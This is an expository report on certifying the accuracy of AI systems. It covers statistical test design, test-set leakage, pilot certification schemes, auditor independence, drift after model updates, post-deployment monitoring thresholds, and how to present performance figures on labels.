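A higher minimum accuracy requires many more test cases. To show that a system is right at least 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 cases if the system makes no mistakes and 473 if it makes one. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so 200 scans from 50 patients provide less evidence than one scan from each of 200 patients.

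### Subgroups and multiple measures

A system that gets 190 of 200 loan decisions right could be right about 178 of 180 employed applicants and only 12 of 20 self-employed ones. It would pass, even though it is wrong about 40% of the self-employed applicants.

Breaking down the results afterwards can reveal a problem like this but can't rule one out. Even if the system had been right about all 20 self-employed applicants, the lower bound on its accuracy for them would be only 86%. To clear a 90% minimum, a group needs at least 29 cases, and the system must get them all right. The tester therefore has to draw a separate sample for each group covered by a claim in the certificate. The same applies to types of error. If one borrower in ten defaults, a random sample of 200 loans contains only about 20 defaults, too few to show how well the system catches them. Nessler and colleagues would let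 testers draw more cases from critical areas, as long as they correct the overall figure for the oversampling.

Testing more measures also makes it more likely that a system will pass one by luck. Suppose a system falls just short of the minimum on ten unrelated measures, and the certifier tests each one at 95% confidence. The chance that it passes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company could choose which results to advertise, it would often be able to make a false claim. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend making each test stricter to allow for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% risk of error by the number of tests. With ten tests, the certifier would require 99.5% confidence in each.

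If a system has to pass every test, as TÜV AUSTRIA requires, adding measures doesn't make an undeserved certificate more likely. A system that falls short on one measure must still pass that test by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other tests there are, so correcting for the number of tests is stricter than necessary. Extra tests make it harder for good systems to pass, however. A system that is truly right 95% of the time on ten unrelated measures, each tested on its own 200 cases, passes any one test 80% of the time but all ten only 11% of the time. A scheme with many compulsory measures therefore needs larger samples.

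Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A system with accuracy just below 90% has about a 3% chance of passing a 200-case test. If its maker can apply five times, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 15%. A certifier could require a longer test after each failure, or publish the number of attempts.

### Keeping the test cases secret

A test is a poor measure of a system's performance if the developer knew the cases beforehand. Nessler and colleagues call fixed test sets for certification a "popular fallacy", because nobody could ever rule out that information about the cases had leaked into the training. They don't measure how often this happens, but certificates are worth money, so developers would have a strong incentive to find out what is in the test.

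Leaks also happen by accident. Schweighofer and colleagues describe an early version of a well-known pneumonia detection study that used 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. The researchers divided the images at random into a training set and a set for checking the results, so many patients had images in both. The model could then recognise patients instead of pneumonia. In later versions the researchers kept each patient's images in the same set, and the model did worse. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found the same mistake with images taken from a single video.

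The safest test cases are ones that didn't exist when the developer finished the system. After the developer hands over a final version, a tester could ask several hospitals for the records of the next 200 suitable patients. This is slow, and for loans it would take years. The alternative is to keep a secret collection of test cases and draw a new sample from it each time.

Test cases are hard to keep secret if the system runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer receives each case when the tester submits it. The tester then has to either treat those cases as used up or run the system on its own computers. The British BSI's performance service is particularly exposed to this problem because its clients supply the data.

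### When experts disagree

To count errors, a tester needs to know the correct answers. Sometimes a later event or test reveals them, as when a borrower repays a loan or a laboratory examines a tissue sample. In other cases the correct answer depends on a definition. Epic and the Michigan researchers got very different results for the same sepsis model, partly because they defined sepsis differently. A certifier has to choose the definition before the test and state it with the result.

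When the correct answer is a matter of judgment, the tester can ask a panel of experts. Each expert should judge the cases alone and without seeing the AI's answers, which might influence them. The tester then has to decide how to handle cases where the experts disagree.

Leaving out the cases on which experts disagree can change whether a system passes. Suppose three dermatologists agree about 180 of 200 photos and disagree about the other 20, for which the tester uses the majority view. The system matches their answer on 171 of the 180 clear cases and 10 of the 20 disputed ones. If the minimum is 92%, the system passes with 95% on the clear cases alone but fails with 90.5% on all 200. A certifier could reasonably choose either rule. It seems harsh to penalise a system for disagreeing with a split panel, but doctors may want its help most with the disputed cases. The certificate should therefore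 state how many disputed cases there were and how the system did on them.

### Models that can do almost anything

Step one is hardest for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because people use them for everything from recipes to legal advice, and no tester could draw a representative sample of all they might ask. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) point out in *What's Your Context* that established safety methods assume a specific context, and that the way developers build general-purpose models can exceed the limits of those methods.

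A certifier can still test how well an AI system performs in a specific use. For a town's chatbot about building permits, the application domain could be the questions that residents send to the planning office. The tester would collect 200 recent questions, have planning officials write down what a correct answer to each must contain, and count how many the chatbot answers correctly. The certificate would apply to this chatbot with its instructions and documents, and would not cover the same model's answers on income tax.

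Nessler and colleagues considered this possible for "typical first prompts", the questions with which users usually begin. Later parts of a conversation are harder to test because they depend on how the user reacts to the first answer. If a user is trying to get a bad answer, a random sample of ordinary questions doesn't predict how soon they will succeed. Estimating that requires attack tests like the ones for AIUC-1.

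The proposal dates from 2023, when most people used these models to ask questions. For an agent that carries out long tasks, each test case would be a whole task with a checkable result. A scheme could use 200 such cases, but they would cost much more than 200 questions.

### What the pilots established

Researchers have tried out certification schemes on systems for medicine, construction, art and finance.

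The Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certification company CertX developed a Swiss scheme from 38 standards, laws and guidelines. They also evaluated 95 technical methods for testing AI models, according to *AI Assessment in Practice* by Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues. Under the scheme, the applicant chooses the measures, states the performance it expects and justifies its choice. The researchers tried the workflow on two systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites, and showed that a certifier can run many of the tests automatically on real applications. But the paper gives no accuracy results or pass mark for either system, so a reader can't tell whether they deserved a certificate. The researchers left fairness for a later stage and thought general-purpose models would need new requirements. The university says CertX now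 bases its services on the scheme.

The second pilot assessed the emotion-recognition software in RIOT, an art installation that shows a film and changes the plot according to the viewer's facial expression. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, used a detailed questionnaire, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They worked only from documents and calculated no fairness figures. They concluded that the software's reliability could be certified after some improvements to testing and documentation, but its fairness could not, because nobody had defined which groups it should treat equally.

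In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the same researchers then rebuilt the software to test and improve it. The rebuilt copy recognised 54% of expressions correctly. Its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions. The documents had not revealed this. The improved version scored 68.19% against a minimum of 60%, and the researchers judged that it met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

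This pilot best illustrates why certifiers should run the system, but it also shows how a test can fall short of the full procedure. The score for people aged 70 and over was 45.61%, well below the minimum. The researchers accepted this because older people were not the installation's main audience, but said the problem would have to be solved before other uses. A stricter certifier would have excluded older visitors from the certificate's scope or refused to issue one. The test images came from public collections, not from visitors at the installation, and the researchers reported no confidence bound. They also acknowledge that certifying a system they had built themselves is different from an independent check.

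Their decision to count the rise in average confidence from 27% to 78.7% as an improvement is also questionable. If the second figure covers all the test images, the new version is overconfident, because it is right only 68% of the time. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, an earlier paper on the Swiss scheme by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, recommends comparing a system's confidence with its accuracy, which would have exposed the gap.

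The third pilot took place in the financial industry. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle et al., 2025) presents outside certification of individual systems as a temporary solution until the law catches up. It emphasises human rights, fairness, non-discrimination, explainability and accountability, but not accuracy. The pilot is therefore better evidence that an outside certifier can work with a financial company than that the certifier can measure how often a system is right.

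The RAI Institute, which promotes responsible AI, describes a pilot at the Canadian bank ATB Financial that may be the same one. It chose ATB because the bank already had a mature responsible-AI programme, and it brought in the company FAIRLY AI to help test controls that required extra expertise. A less prepared company would probably have found the process harder.

### Who should do the testing?

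The procedure requires expertise in statistics, AI and the system's subject, such as skin cancer or lending, and few organisations have all three. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with safety and security audits of the leading AI companies, suggests that auditors form consortia or hire specialists, much as the RAI Institute did.

Britain is trying to build a profession of AI testers and auditors. According to the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from DSIT, the government's technology department, more than 524 companies offered services to check AI systems in 2024, but independent firms were a fairly small part of this market. ICAEW, an accountants' institute, lists the problems the government found: uneven quality, a shortage of skilled people, limited access to information and the speed at which AI changes. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that UKAS, the national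 accreditation body, had not accredited any of the existing certifications for AI assurance.

The roadmap led to an AI Assurance Consortium. The technology industry association techUK announced its launch in June 2026. In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills each role requires and work out what information testers need from their clients. It expects AI auditing to be the first job with its own professional certification. The government also set up an £11 million fund for new testing tools and methods, according to the consultancy PwC.

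The work on access to information could help performance testing most, because even a skilled tester can do little without access to the system and suitable cases to test it on. A professional certificate for auditors would help less if the scheme they work for has no minimum performance requirement. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, but auditing a management system takes different skills from testing a diagnostic program.

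### Who should pay?

Zeltser's comparison of AIUC-1 to the credit-rating agencies also applies to many other schemes, because the company that wants the certificate usually pays the certifier and often chooses it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) warns that the industry can gain influence over certifiers, and recommends that certifiers disclose conflicts of interest and that their results be compared regularly. Performance results would be easy to compare, since two testers who draw separate samples from the same application domain should get similar scores.

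Strong evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published a two-year experiment on this system in 2013. Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, arranged for them to be paid from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

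The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the payment change alone mattered. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a chatbot's advice. But an AI certification scheme could copy all three changes. Companies would pay the scheme, which would assign the testers and have a second tester repeat some of the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

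Small companies might not be able to afford the test. Nessler and colleagues accept that testing will take a lot of effort for many applications, because reliable results need many cases. Suppose a skin-cancer test uses 200 photos, and three dermatologists each judge every photo and charge €15 per photo. Their work alone would cost €9,000, a minor expense for a large manufacturer but a significant one for a start-up with four employees.

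A shared test facility could spread the cost of testing across companies. It might collect 2,000 photos, pay for the expert judgments once and draw a different 200 for each company. If the facility ran every system on its own computers and told the companies only their total scores, it could use the photos many times without revealing them. It would still have to replace some photos regularly, because a company that applied often enough could work out from its scores what kinds of photo the facility had.

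## How long does a performance certificate stay valid when the system changes?

A performance certificate is based on a test of one version of a system on one set of cases. The result may no longer hold if the company updates the system, the cases change, or people use it for a new purpose. An expiry date alone gives little protection, because any of these changes can happen a week after the test.

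### A new version

INSIGHT CXR is software from the South Korean company Lunit that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. It gives each X-ray a score, and the health programme using it chooses the cut-off above which people get a laboratory test. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran an older and a newer version on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City whose laboratory results they already had.

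| Version | Cut-off | People with tuberculosis it flagged | People without tuberculosis it cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
| Newer | 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| Newer | 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% |

With the old cut-off, the newer version found 17 more people with tuberculosis but also flagged 553 more people without it. It did about as well as the older version once the cut-off was changed. The newer version was slightly better at ranking people by risk, so Lunit could truthfully have called it an improvement. But a clinic that installed it and kept the old cut-off would have ordered 36% more laboratory tests. Codlin and colleagues criticise developers for giving health programmes little guidance on such changes.

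The same thing happened with CAD4TB, a competing product. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* found that version 7 was better than version 6 but needed a very different cut-off. A certificate therefore has to cover the settings as well as the software.

These clinics could at least find out that they had a new version. Many companies build their products on a language model hosted by another company, which can change the model without telling them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models over more than four months. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words and found at least 37 likely changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 models. The 14 models hosted by Fireworks changed about twice a year each. The method detects changes, but not whether the answers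 got worse.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models this way. Seven publish numerical safety results, but an outsider could not confirm for any of the nine that the model answering a request was the one the company had evaluated. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. If a town's planning chatbot ran on such a model, its certificate could become outdated without anyone at the town hall changing anything.

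*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that companies test a new model themselves and block it if it fails. That works only if the model's host lets them keep using the old one.

### The same version, different cases

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a program called CAN to predict which patients will go to hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied one unchanged version to the records of more than five million veterans a year and flagged the tenth with the highest scores as high-risk. The share of flagged veterans who went to hospital or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

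Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years. The program also caught about the same share of the patients who went to hospital or died, roughly 48%. But that group had shrunk from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, while the program still flagged one veteran in ten, which explains most of the increase in false alarms. A certificate stating how likely a flagged patient was to need hospital care would therefore have become wrong, even though one stating only the accuracy would still have been correct.

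### A new use

Medical AI trained on adults often does worse on children. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies in which researchers tested adult-trained models on children without adapting them, and all but two reported worse performance. For lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, the models detected 68–100% of nodules in adults but 26–68% in children. The models did worst on children aged two and under.

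"Children" may still be too broad a description. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* tested three commercial programs on 3,414 X-rays of injured children. The programs detected 88–95% of the injuries in forearms and lower legs, but 73–92% of those in elbows. A hospital that knew only the forearm results would have overestimated how many elbow injuries the programs would detect.

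A system's performance can change when its users change, even if the cases stay the same. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three language models ten written medical scenarios, and the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When members of the public used the same models on the same scenarios, they named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. People who used a search engine or their own knowledge did better. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information.

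The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing information. But testing a chatbot on complete, well-written case descriptions still doesn't justify certifying it for patients who type two lines on their phones.

### Certifying the process instead

A company may replace its system before a certifier has finished testing it. A certificate for the development process doesn't have this problem. A single test of the old version doesn't protect customers against an update like Lunit's, but they have some protection if the company tests every version on new cases before release, watches for errors afterwards and can return to the previous version.

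Repeated testing is also expensive. In the skin-cancer example, the dermatologists' work cost €9,000 per test, so testing ten releases would cost €90,000. Customers may also have to keep using a version with a known fault while they wait for the new certificate.

The German BSI, which has dealt with this problem in software security, traditionally certifies exact versions. Its *Current certificates according to CC* lists a February 2025 certificate for version 1.0.1 of the L4Re separation kernel, a program that keeps different parts of a computer apart. According to PresseBox, version 1.0.2 got its own certificate in April 2026.

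The German BSI was due to start piloting a faster procedure for health apps in February 2026, according to Fiscal Solutions' *BSI Enables Faster Software Updates Without Recertification*. A company can have its development process certified under guideline TR-03185. The certificate lasts three years, with annual audits, and during that time the company can update its certified apps without recertification or notifying the BSI. Mittelstand Cafe's *DUX Healthcare erhält als erstes Unternehmen in Deutschland die Zertifizierung* (2026) reported the first certificate in August. The long-term goal is to allow updates without involving test laboratories or certifiers, according to a conference talk summary, ICCC's *Certification Strategy of the Federal Office for Information Security* (2026).

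Certification under BSI TR-03161 concerns security. secuvera's *Medizinprodukt „WundFit“ erfolgreich nach BSI TR-03161 zertifiziert* (2026) describes what a test laboratory examined in an app for people with chronic wounds, including its encryption, login and source code. A federal agency other than the BSI judges whether such apps benefit patients.

A good process does not ensure accuracy, because the company still decides what result is good enough, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. A company whose latest version is right 70% of the time could hold the same process certificate as one whose system is right 95% of the time, and customers couldn't tell the two apart. If companies don't have to report updates, the certifier couldn't either. This may be a reasonable trade-off for fixing security holes quickly, but it is harder to justify when an update can double the number of false alarms.

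The German procedure relies on the process only after the app has passed its own security test. A performance scheme could similarly have an outside tester test the first version, then let companies with a certified process run some of the later tests themselves.

### Which changes need a new test?

A performance certificate should identify everything that affects the system's outputs. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends a locked model version for each release, with a record of the data and other software behind it. For a chatbot, the certificate should also identify its instructions and documents. Hosted models are harder to identify, but Abraham and Bucknall found one host, Replicate, that labels each version with a code calculated from its contents. A tester who records the code can later check whether the model is still the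 same.

Recital 96 of the EU Cybersecurity Act asks security schemes to specify which updates require recertification or a narrower certificate. A performance scheme could use rules like these:

| Change | What the company must do | Effect on the certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New screen design, same model and settings | Show that the outputs on stored cases are unchanged | Extends to the new version |
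| New model, cut-off, instructions or documents | Pass a new performance test before release | Covers only the old version until then |
| New group of patients or customers | Pass a test on cases from that group | Excludes the group until then |

The second rule would require a test after even a small change to the instructions, because a company can't know in advance that a change is harmless. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends that developers repeat every test from before the original launch whenever they refine a model. *Beyond overall accuracy* adds a "shadow evaluation", in which the new version runs alongside the old one without influencing any decisions.

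The US already lets medical device manufacturers get changes approved in advance. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future updates with its application to sell a device. *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists the plan's three parts: the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a change covered by the plan needs no new application, but other changes may.

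Suppose a company sells a program that finds fractures in adults. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new X-ray machines, provided the new version still finds at least 92% of the fractures in 500 fresh cases. The company could release the update as soon as it passed. If the plan didn't mention children, it wouldn't cover a version for them.

This suits a performance certificate better than the German procedure does, because the regulator can see both the change and the test beforehand. A voluntary scheme could copy the plan and have an outsider run the test. But the FDA's guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes. A plan for updates also doesn't help when the patients change and the software stays the same, so someone still has to monitor the system.

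### How many errors should trigger a retest?

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. Dolin and colleagues want monitoring to use formal statistical tests, so that an alarm doesn't depend on someone's impression that the system has got worse.

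Suppose a system has a certified accuracy of 95%, and the scheme's minimum is 90%. Every month, an expert checks 200 randomly chosen cases. If nothing has changed, the sample will contain 10 errors on average, but some months will have more by chance. The table shows three possible alarm rules.

| Errors that trigger a retest | False alarm in one month | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance of an alarm in one month if accuracy has fallen to 90% |
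| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 or more | 4.4% | 42% | 86% |
| 18 or more | 1.2% | 14% | 72% |
| 20 or more | 0.3% | 3% | 53% |

Over a year, the 16-error rule would send almost half of all unchanged systems for a needless retest, even though it looks strict enough for a single month. An 18-error rule is a reasonable compromise. If accuracy fell to 90% and stayed there, it would raise an alarm within two months 92% of the time.

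Smaller declines are harder to detect. At a true accuracy of 93%, the 18-error rule would raise an alarm in only about one month in six. Combining several months of results would help, because a system that makes 14 errors month after month is probably no longer 95% accurate.

The retest should use more cases than the monthly check, because a 200-case test too often fails systems that are still right 95% of the time.

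Some results are bad enough that the certifier should suspend the certificate at once, without making users wait for a retest. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. In this example, the stop threshold for suspension could be 28 errors, because a system with a true accuracy of 90% would reach it only about 4% of the time.

The monthly check has to count the errors that matter to users. Overall accuracy stayed the same in the veterans' program, so an alarm based on it would have missed the change. The Veterans Health Administration would have needed a separate alarm for the share of flagged patients who later needed hospital care or died.

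A bank can't check the accuracy of its loan decisions every month, because it takes years to learn which borrowers repay. It can still monitor whether its applicants are changing, for example whether more of them are self-employed. Such a change is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system has got worse. In the veterans' data, 19 of the program's inputs had shifted markedly, yet retraining the program without them didn't reduce the decline in its performance.

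### Expiry and suspension

An expiry date protects users against changes that monitoring misses. There is no good general figure for how long a certificate should last. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but warns that 91% is not the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

The veterans' program shows why an expiry date can't replace monitoring. Its performance hardly changed between 2016 and 2018, and the clearest changes came with the pandemic. Yearly retests before the pandemic would have found little change, and a three-year certificate issued when the program went into use in January 2019 would have stayed valid throughout 2020.

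A suspension helps users only if they hear about it. The company has no commercial reason to announce it, and an old mark can stay on a website or in a brochure for years. The certifier should therefore keep a public register that lists the certified version, the date of the last test, and any suspension with its date and reason. Suspended and withdrawn certificates should remain on the register, because a hospital that used the system in March may need to know in June that the certifier suspended the certificate in April.

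## How should performance be shown on a label?

For most uses, the best format is probably a few counts in plain language with a link to the full report, because a single accuracy figure can mislead. Researchers have tested parts of this format, but apparently not the whole.

### Why one accuracy figure can mislead

Suppose 2% of people have a certain disease, and an AI screening program catches 95% of the people who have it and clears 95% of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, the program would correctly flag 19 of the 20 who have the disease and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 who don't. Only 19 of the 68 people flagged, or about 28%, would have the disease.

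| | Program raises an alarm | Program gives the all-clear | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the disease | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Doesn't have it | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Everyone | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The program wrongly flags only 5% of healthy people, but there are so many healthy people that false alarms outnumber correct ones. Only 19 of the 68 alarms are correct. An all-clear is much more dependable, since 931 of 932 are correct.

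The program is right about 950 people in 1,000, so its overall accuracy is 95%. A program that told everybody they were healthy would never find a case, but it would be right about 980 people, so a hospital that compared the two on accuracy alone would buy it.

The results also depend on who takes the test. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same program would raise 230 alarms per 1,000 patients, and 190 of them (83%) would be right, though its accuracy would still be 95%. A label therefore has to state which group of people its figures describe.

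Counts are easier to reason with than percentages, though many people still struggle. In experiments with problems like this one, reviewed by McDowell and Jacobs in 2017, about 24% of participants found the right answer when given counts, compared with 4% when given percentages. Those participants had to work out the answer themselves, but a certifier can print it on the label: "Of 68 alarms, 19 are right."

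### Four possible formats

The table compares four formats for the screening program. The patient is the end-user, the doctor is a professional user, and the hospital is the buyer.

| Format | What a patient learns | What a doctor learns | What a hospital learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass mark | The program met some criteria, which may not include accuracy | The same, with no help in judging a particular result | The program met a minimum, as did every certified competitor |
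| Pass mark with a stated scope, such as "accuracy not assessed" | Whether anyone tested the program's accuracy | Whether she has to look elsewhere for error rates | Which figures it still has to ask for |
| Graded label, such as A to E | Roughly how good the program is | Little about which errors to expect | Which programs to shortlist, if the grade covers what matters to the hospital |
| Short table of results with a link | How often an alarm is right | How far to rely on an alarm or an all-clear | Error rates to compare, with details for each patient group in the report |

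The easiest improvement is to state what the label doesn't cover. A scheme that tests only security and data protection could add "accuracy not assessed" to its mark without testing anything new. Companies would probably dislike the phrase, so the certifier should make it part of the mark, where they can't leave it out. It is unclear how well this would work. In the robo-advisor study, a certificate with a similar sentence didn't raise trust, but neither did a proof that the adviser worked correctly, so the sentence may not be the reason.

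### When the less accurate system gets the better grade

A grade is quicker to read than a table, but it can hide what the reader wants to know. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues interviewed 16 people about two prototype labels for two image-recognition programs. The labels were modelled on the EU's energy label for appliances.

| | Program graded A | Program graded C |
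| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Robustness to altered images | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy per image (watt-seconds) | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| Time per image (seconds) | 1.29 | 2.35 |

The program with the better grade gives many more wrong answers. It gets an A because the grade combines all four measures, and it is faster and uses less than half the energy. The program may be a sensible choice for sorting holiday photos on a phone, but not for detecting tumours.

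Users of the prototype can also change how much each measure counts. One interviewee liked this because he could find out what his boss wanted, set the weights to match and print the label. A company applying for a certificate could adjust the weights until its product got an A, so the certifier has to set fixed weights. Giving accuracy its own grade would be safer still, because if one grade covered both accuracy and privacy, good encryption could make up for wrong answers.

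Accuracy figures need context. These programs had to choose among 1,000 categories, so guessing would be right only 0.1% of the time, and an accuracy of 63% is better than it sounds. A label could show the accuracy that guessing, or always giving the same answer, would achieve on the same cases.

The interviewees often misunderstood the prototypes. In an earlier version of the paper, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) counted 20 passages showing confusion about the overall grade, 18 about robustness and 15 about accuracy. One person thought "robustness" meant the model rarely hallucinated. Eleven of the 16 interviewees rated themselves as AI engineers or experts, so the general public would probably find the labels harder to understand.

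The labels gave the first program's accuracy as "63.2031 [%]" under the term "Top1 Accuracy", without explaining the term. A sentence such as "right about 63 pictures in 100" might have caused much less confusion. The interviewees suggested adding a second page that explains the measures. Other ideas were letter ratings in addition to colours and an interactive version for different readers, according to *AI Labels*, a summary by the Lamarr Institute, the research institute where the team developed the labels.

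### What people read into a colour

Grades affect what people think of a product. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a three-level label for data security and privacy. People trusted products with a higher level more, felt less anxious about them and were willing to pay more for them.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness on 100 people. The colour summed up how well a product met the seven criteria of the European Commission's expert group. Trust and willingness to use the product again rose with the level of trustworthiness shown, while advertising slogans made no difference.

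Participants knew the seven criteria but not how well a product had to meet them to get a green light. Pfeuffer set no thresholds because the products were imaginary and objective rules for such grades didn't yet exist. The experiments therefore show that people respond strongly to grades, but not whether grades lead them to the right level of trust. If people trust a green light this readily, a certifier that sets the threshold for green too low could cause a lot of over-trust.

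In both experiments, participants rated products without a label about the same as products with the middle level. A company whose product would get a red light could therefore do better by showing no label. In a voluntary scheme, red lights would probably be rare, and customers would keep overrating unlabelled products. Pfeuffer concludes that graded labels should be compulsory.

The 2025 experiment also compared the graphic label with a text version that conveyed the same levels. The text version led to more trust, but people would pay more for products with the graphic one. Neither result shows which version people understood better, and that matters more when choosing a format.

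In the 2026 experiment, participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to both red and green grades, so grades may be least useful to the people who most need help. Pfeuffer treats this result with caution, partly because some ratings were already too low to fall much further.

### Would anyone read the figures?

A serious objection to printing performance figures is that most users would ignore or misread them. The US health agency ONC made this argument when it abolished its model cards, which it said clinicians rarely opened. Some of Fischer and colleagues' interviewees also expected technical figures to overwhelm or bore ordinary users, and one thought most people cared only whether the result was correct.

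The lay people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed wanted the Digital Trust Label to include accuracy figures. The market experiment by Erlei and colleagues shows that people can also use such figures to avoid bad systems. The participants' task was easy, though, because every figure was close to either 65% or 90%, and a low one always meant a bad system. Customers would find it harder to choose between systems labelled 84% and 87%, especially if the companies had tested them on different cases.

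The figures can also protect people who never read them, because a hospital's purchasing team may check them, and a journalist or competitor can point out that a popular product performs badly. This doesn't help someone choosing a health app on her phone, so the most important result has to be on the label as well as in the report.

Another reason to print accuracy is that a label may influence what people pay attention to. Fischer and colleagues noticed that their interviewees hardly mentioned energy use until they saw it on the labels, and then discussed it a lot. The evidence is weak because the interviewers had also asked how important energy use was. But if the effect is real, a label that lists only encryption and consent could draw attention away from the system's wrong answers.

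### What people are told and what they see

Users may care less about the accuracy figure on a label once they have used the system. In 2019, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and that the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated accuracy.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two influences by asking 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Participants first learned the AI's overall accuracy in plain terms. Then, for each photo, they saw the AI's estimate of how likely melanoma was, how dependable its answer was, and which parts of the photo had influenced it.

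Five groups got different briefings. The first saw no examples, the second saw two in which the AI was confident, the third saw two in which it was unsure, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's answer. Each person also got one of five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others.

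Only the briefing about blurred and rotated photos clearly affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance. Compared with the group that saw no examples, it made a clear difference on three of six performance measures when people rated their trust, and on four of six when they estimated accuracy. The examples alone had little effect. Specific warnings, such as "unreliable on blurred photos", may therefore be more useful on a label than sample results.

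The briefing and the set of cases people saw mattered about equally for how much they trusted the AI. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, and the briefing another 5.4%. Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases mattered more, because the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the briefing added about 3%. But the AI's performance differed between sets, so that gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same trust rating.

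Participants also never learned which assessments were correct. This may be why their judgments didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases. The study can't show how people would have reacted to mistakes they knew about, but it resembles lending and hiring, where experience can't replace published figures. Experience also can't replace them for buyers who haven't used the system yet.

### What a label could contain

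A label for the screening program could look like this:

| Item | Text on the label |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | Security, data protection and accuracy tested |
| Result per 1,000 adults | 20 have the disease. The program finds 19 and misses 1. |
| Alarms | 68, of which 19 are right and 49 are false |
| Limits | Not tested on children. Unreliable on blurred images. |
| Test | Version 4.2, June 2026 |
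| Full report | A code that opens the certifier's register |

The full report would give the method, the results for each patient group, and the range of error from testing a limited number of people. If that range is wide, the label should use its cautious end, for example "finds at least 18".

Interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay people, published in 2026 by Gaballah and colleagues, support some of these choices. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary of the study, lay people saw certification more positively, while the experts' trust depended on how rigorous the process was. Experts would need the full report to judge that. The experts wanted new checks after updates, while lay people preferred yearly checks. Printing the version and test date on the label would let both groups see whether the result was still current.

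To prevent fake certificates, lay people wanted strict laws and penalties, while experts suggested technical measures such as digital labels. One simple measure would be a code that opens the certifier's register, because a company could copy the printed mark but couldn't add its product to the register.

For medical AI, the experts wanted certifiers to test the doctor and the AI together. The label could then show how many cases doctors find alone and how many with the program's help. A hospital would learn more from this than from the program's own score, but the test would cost more because doctors would have to take part.

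### The missing experiment

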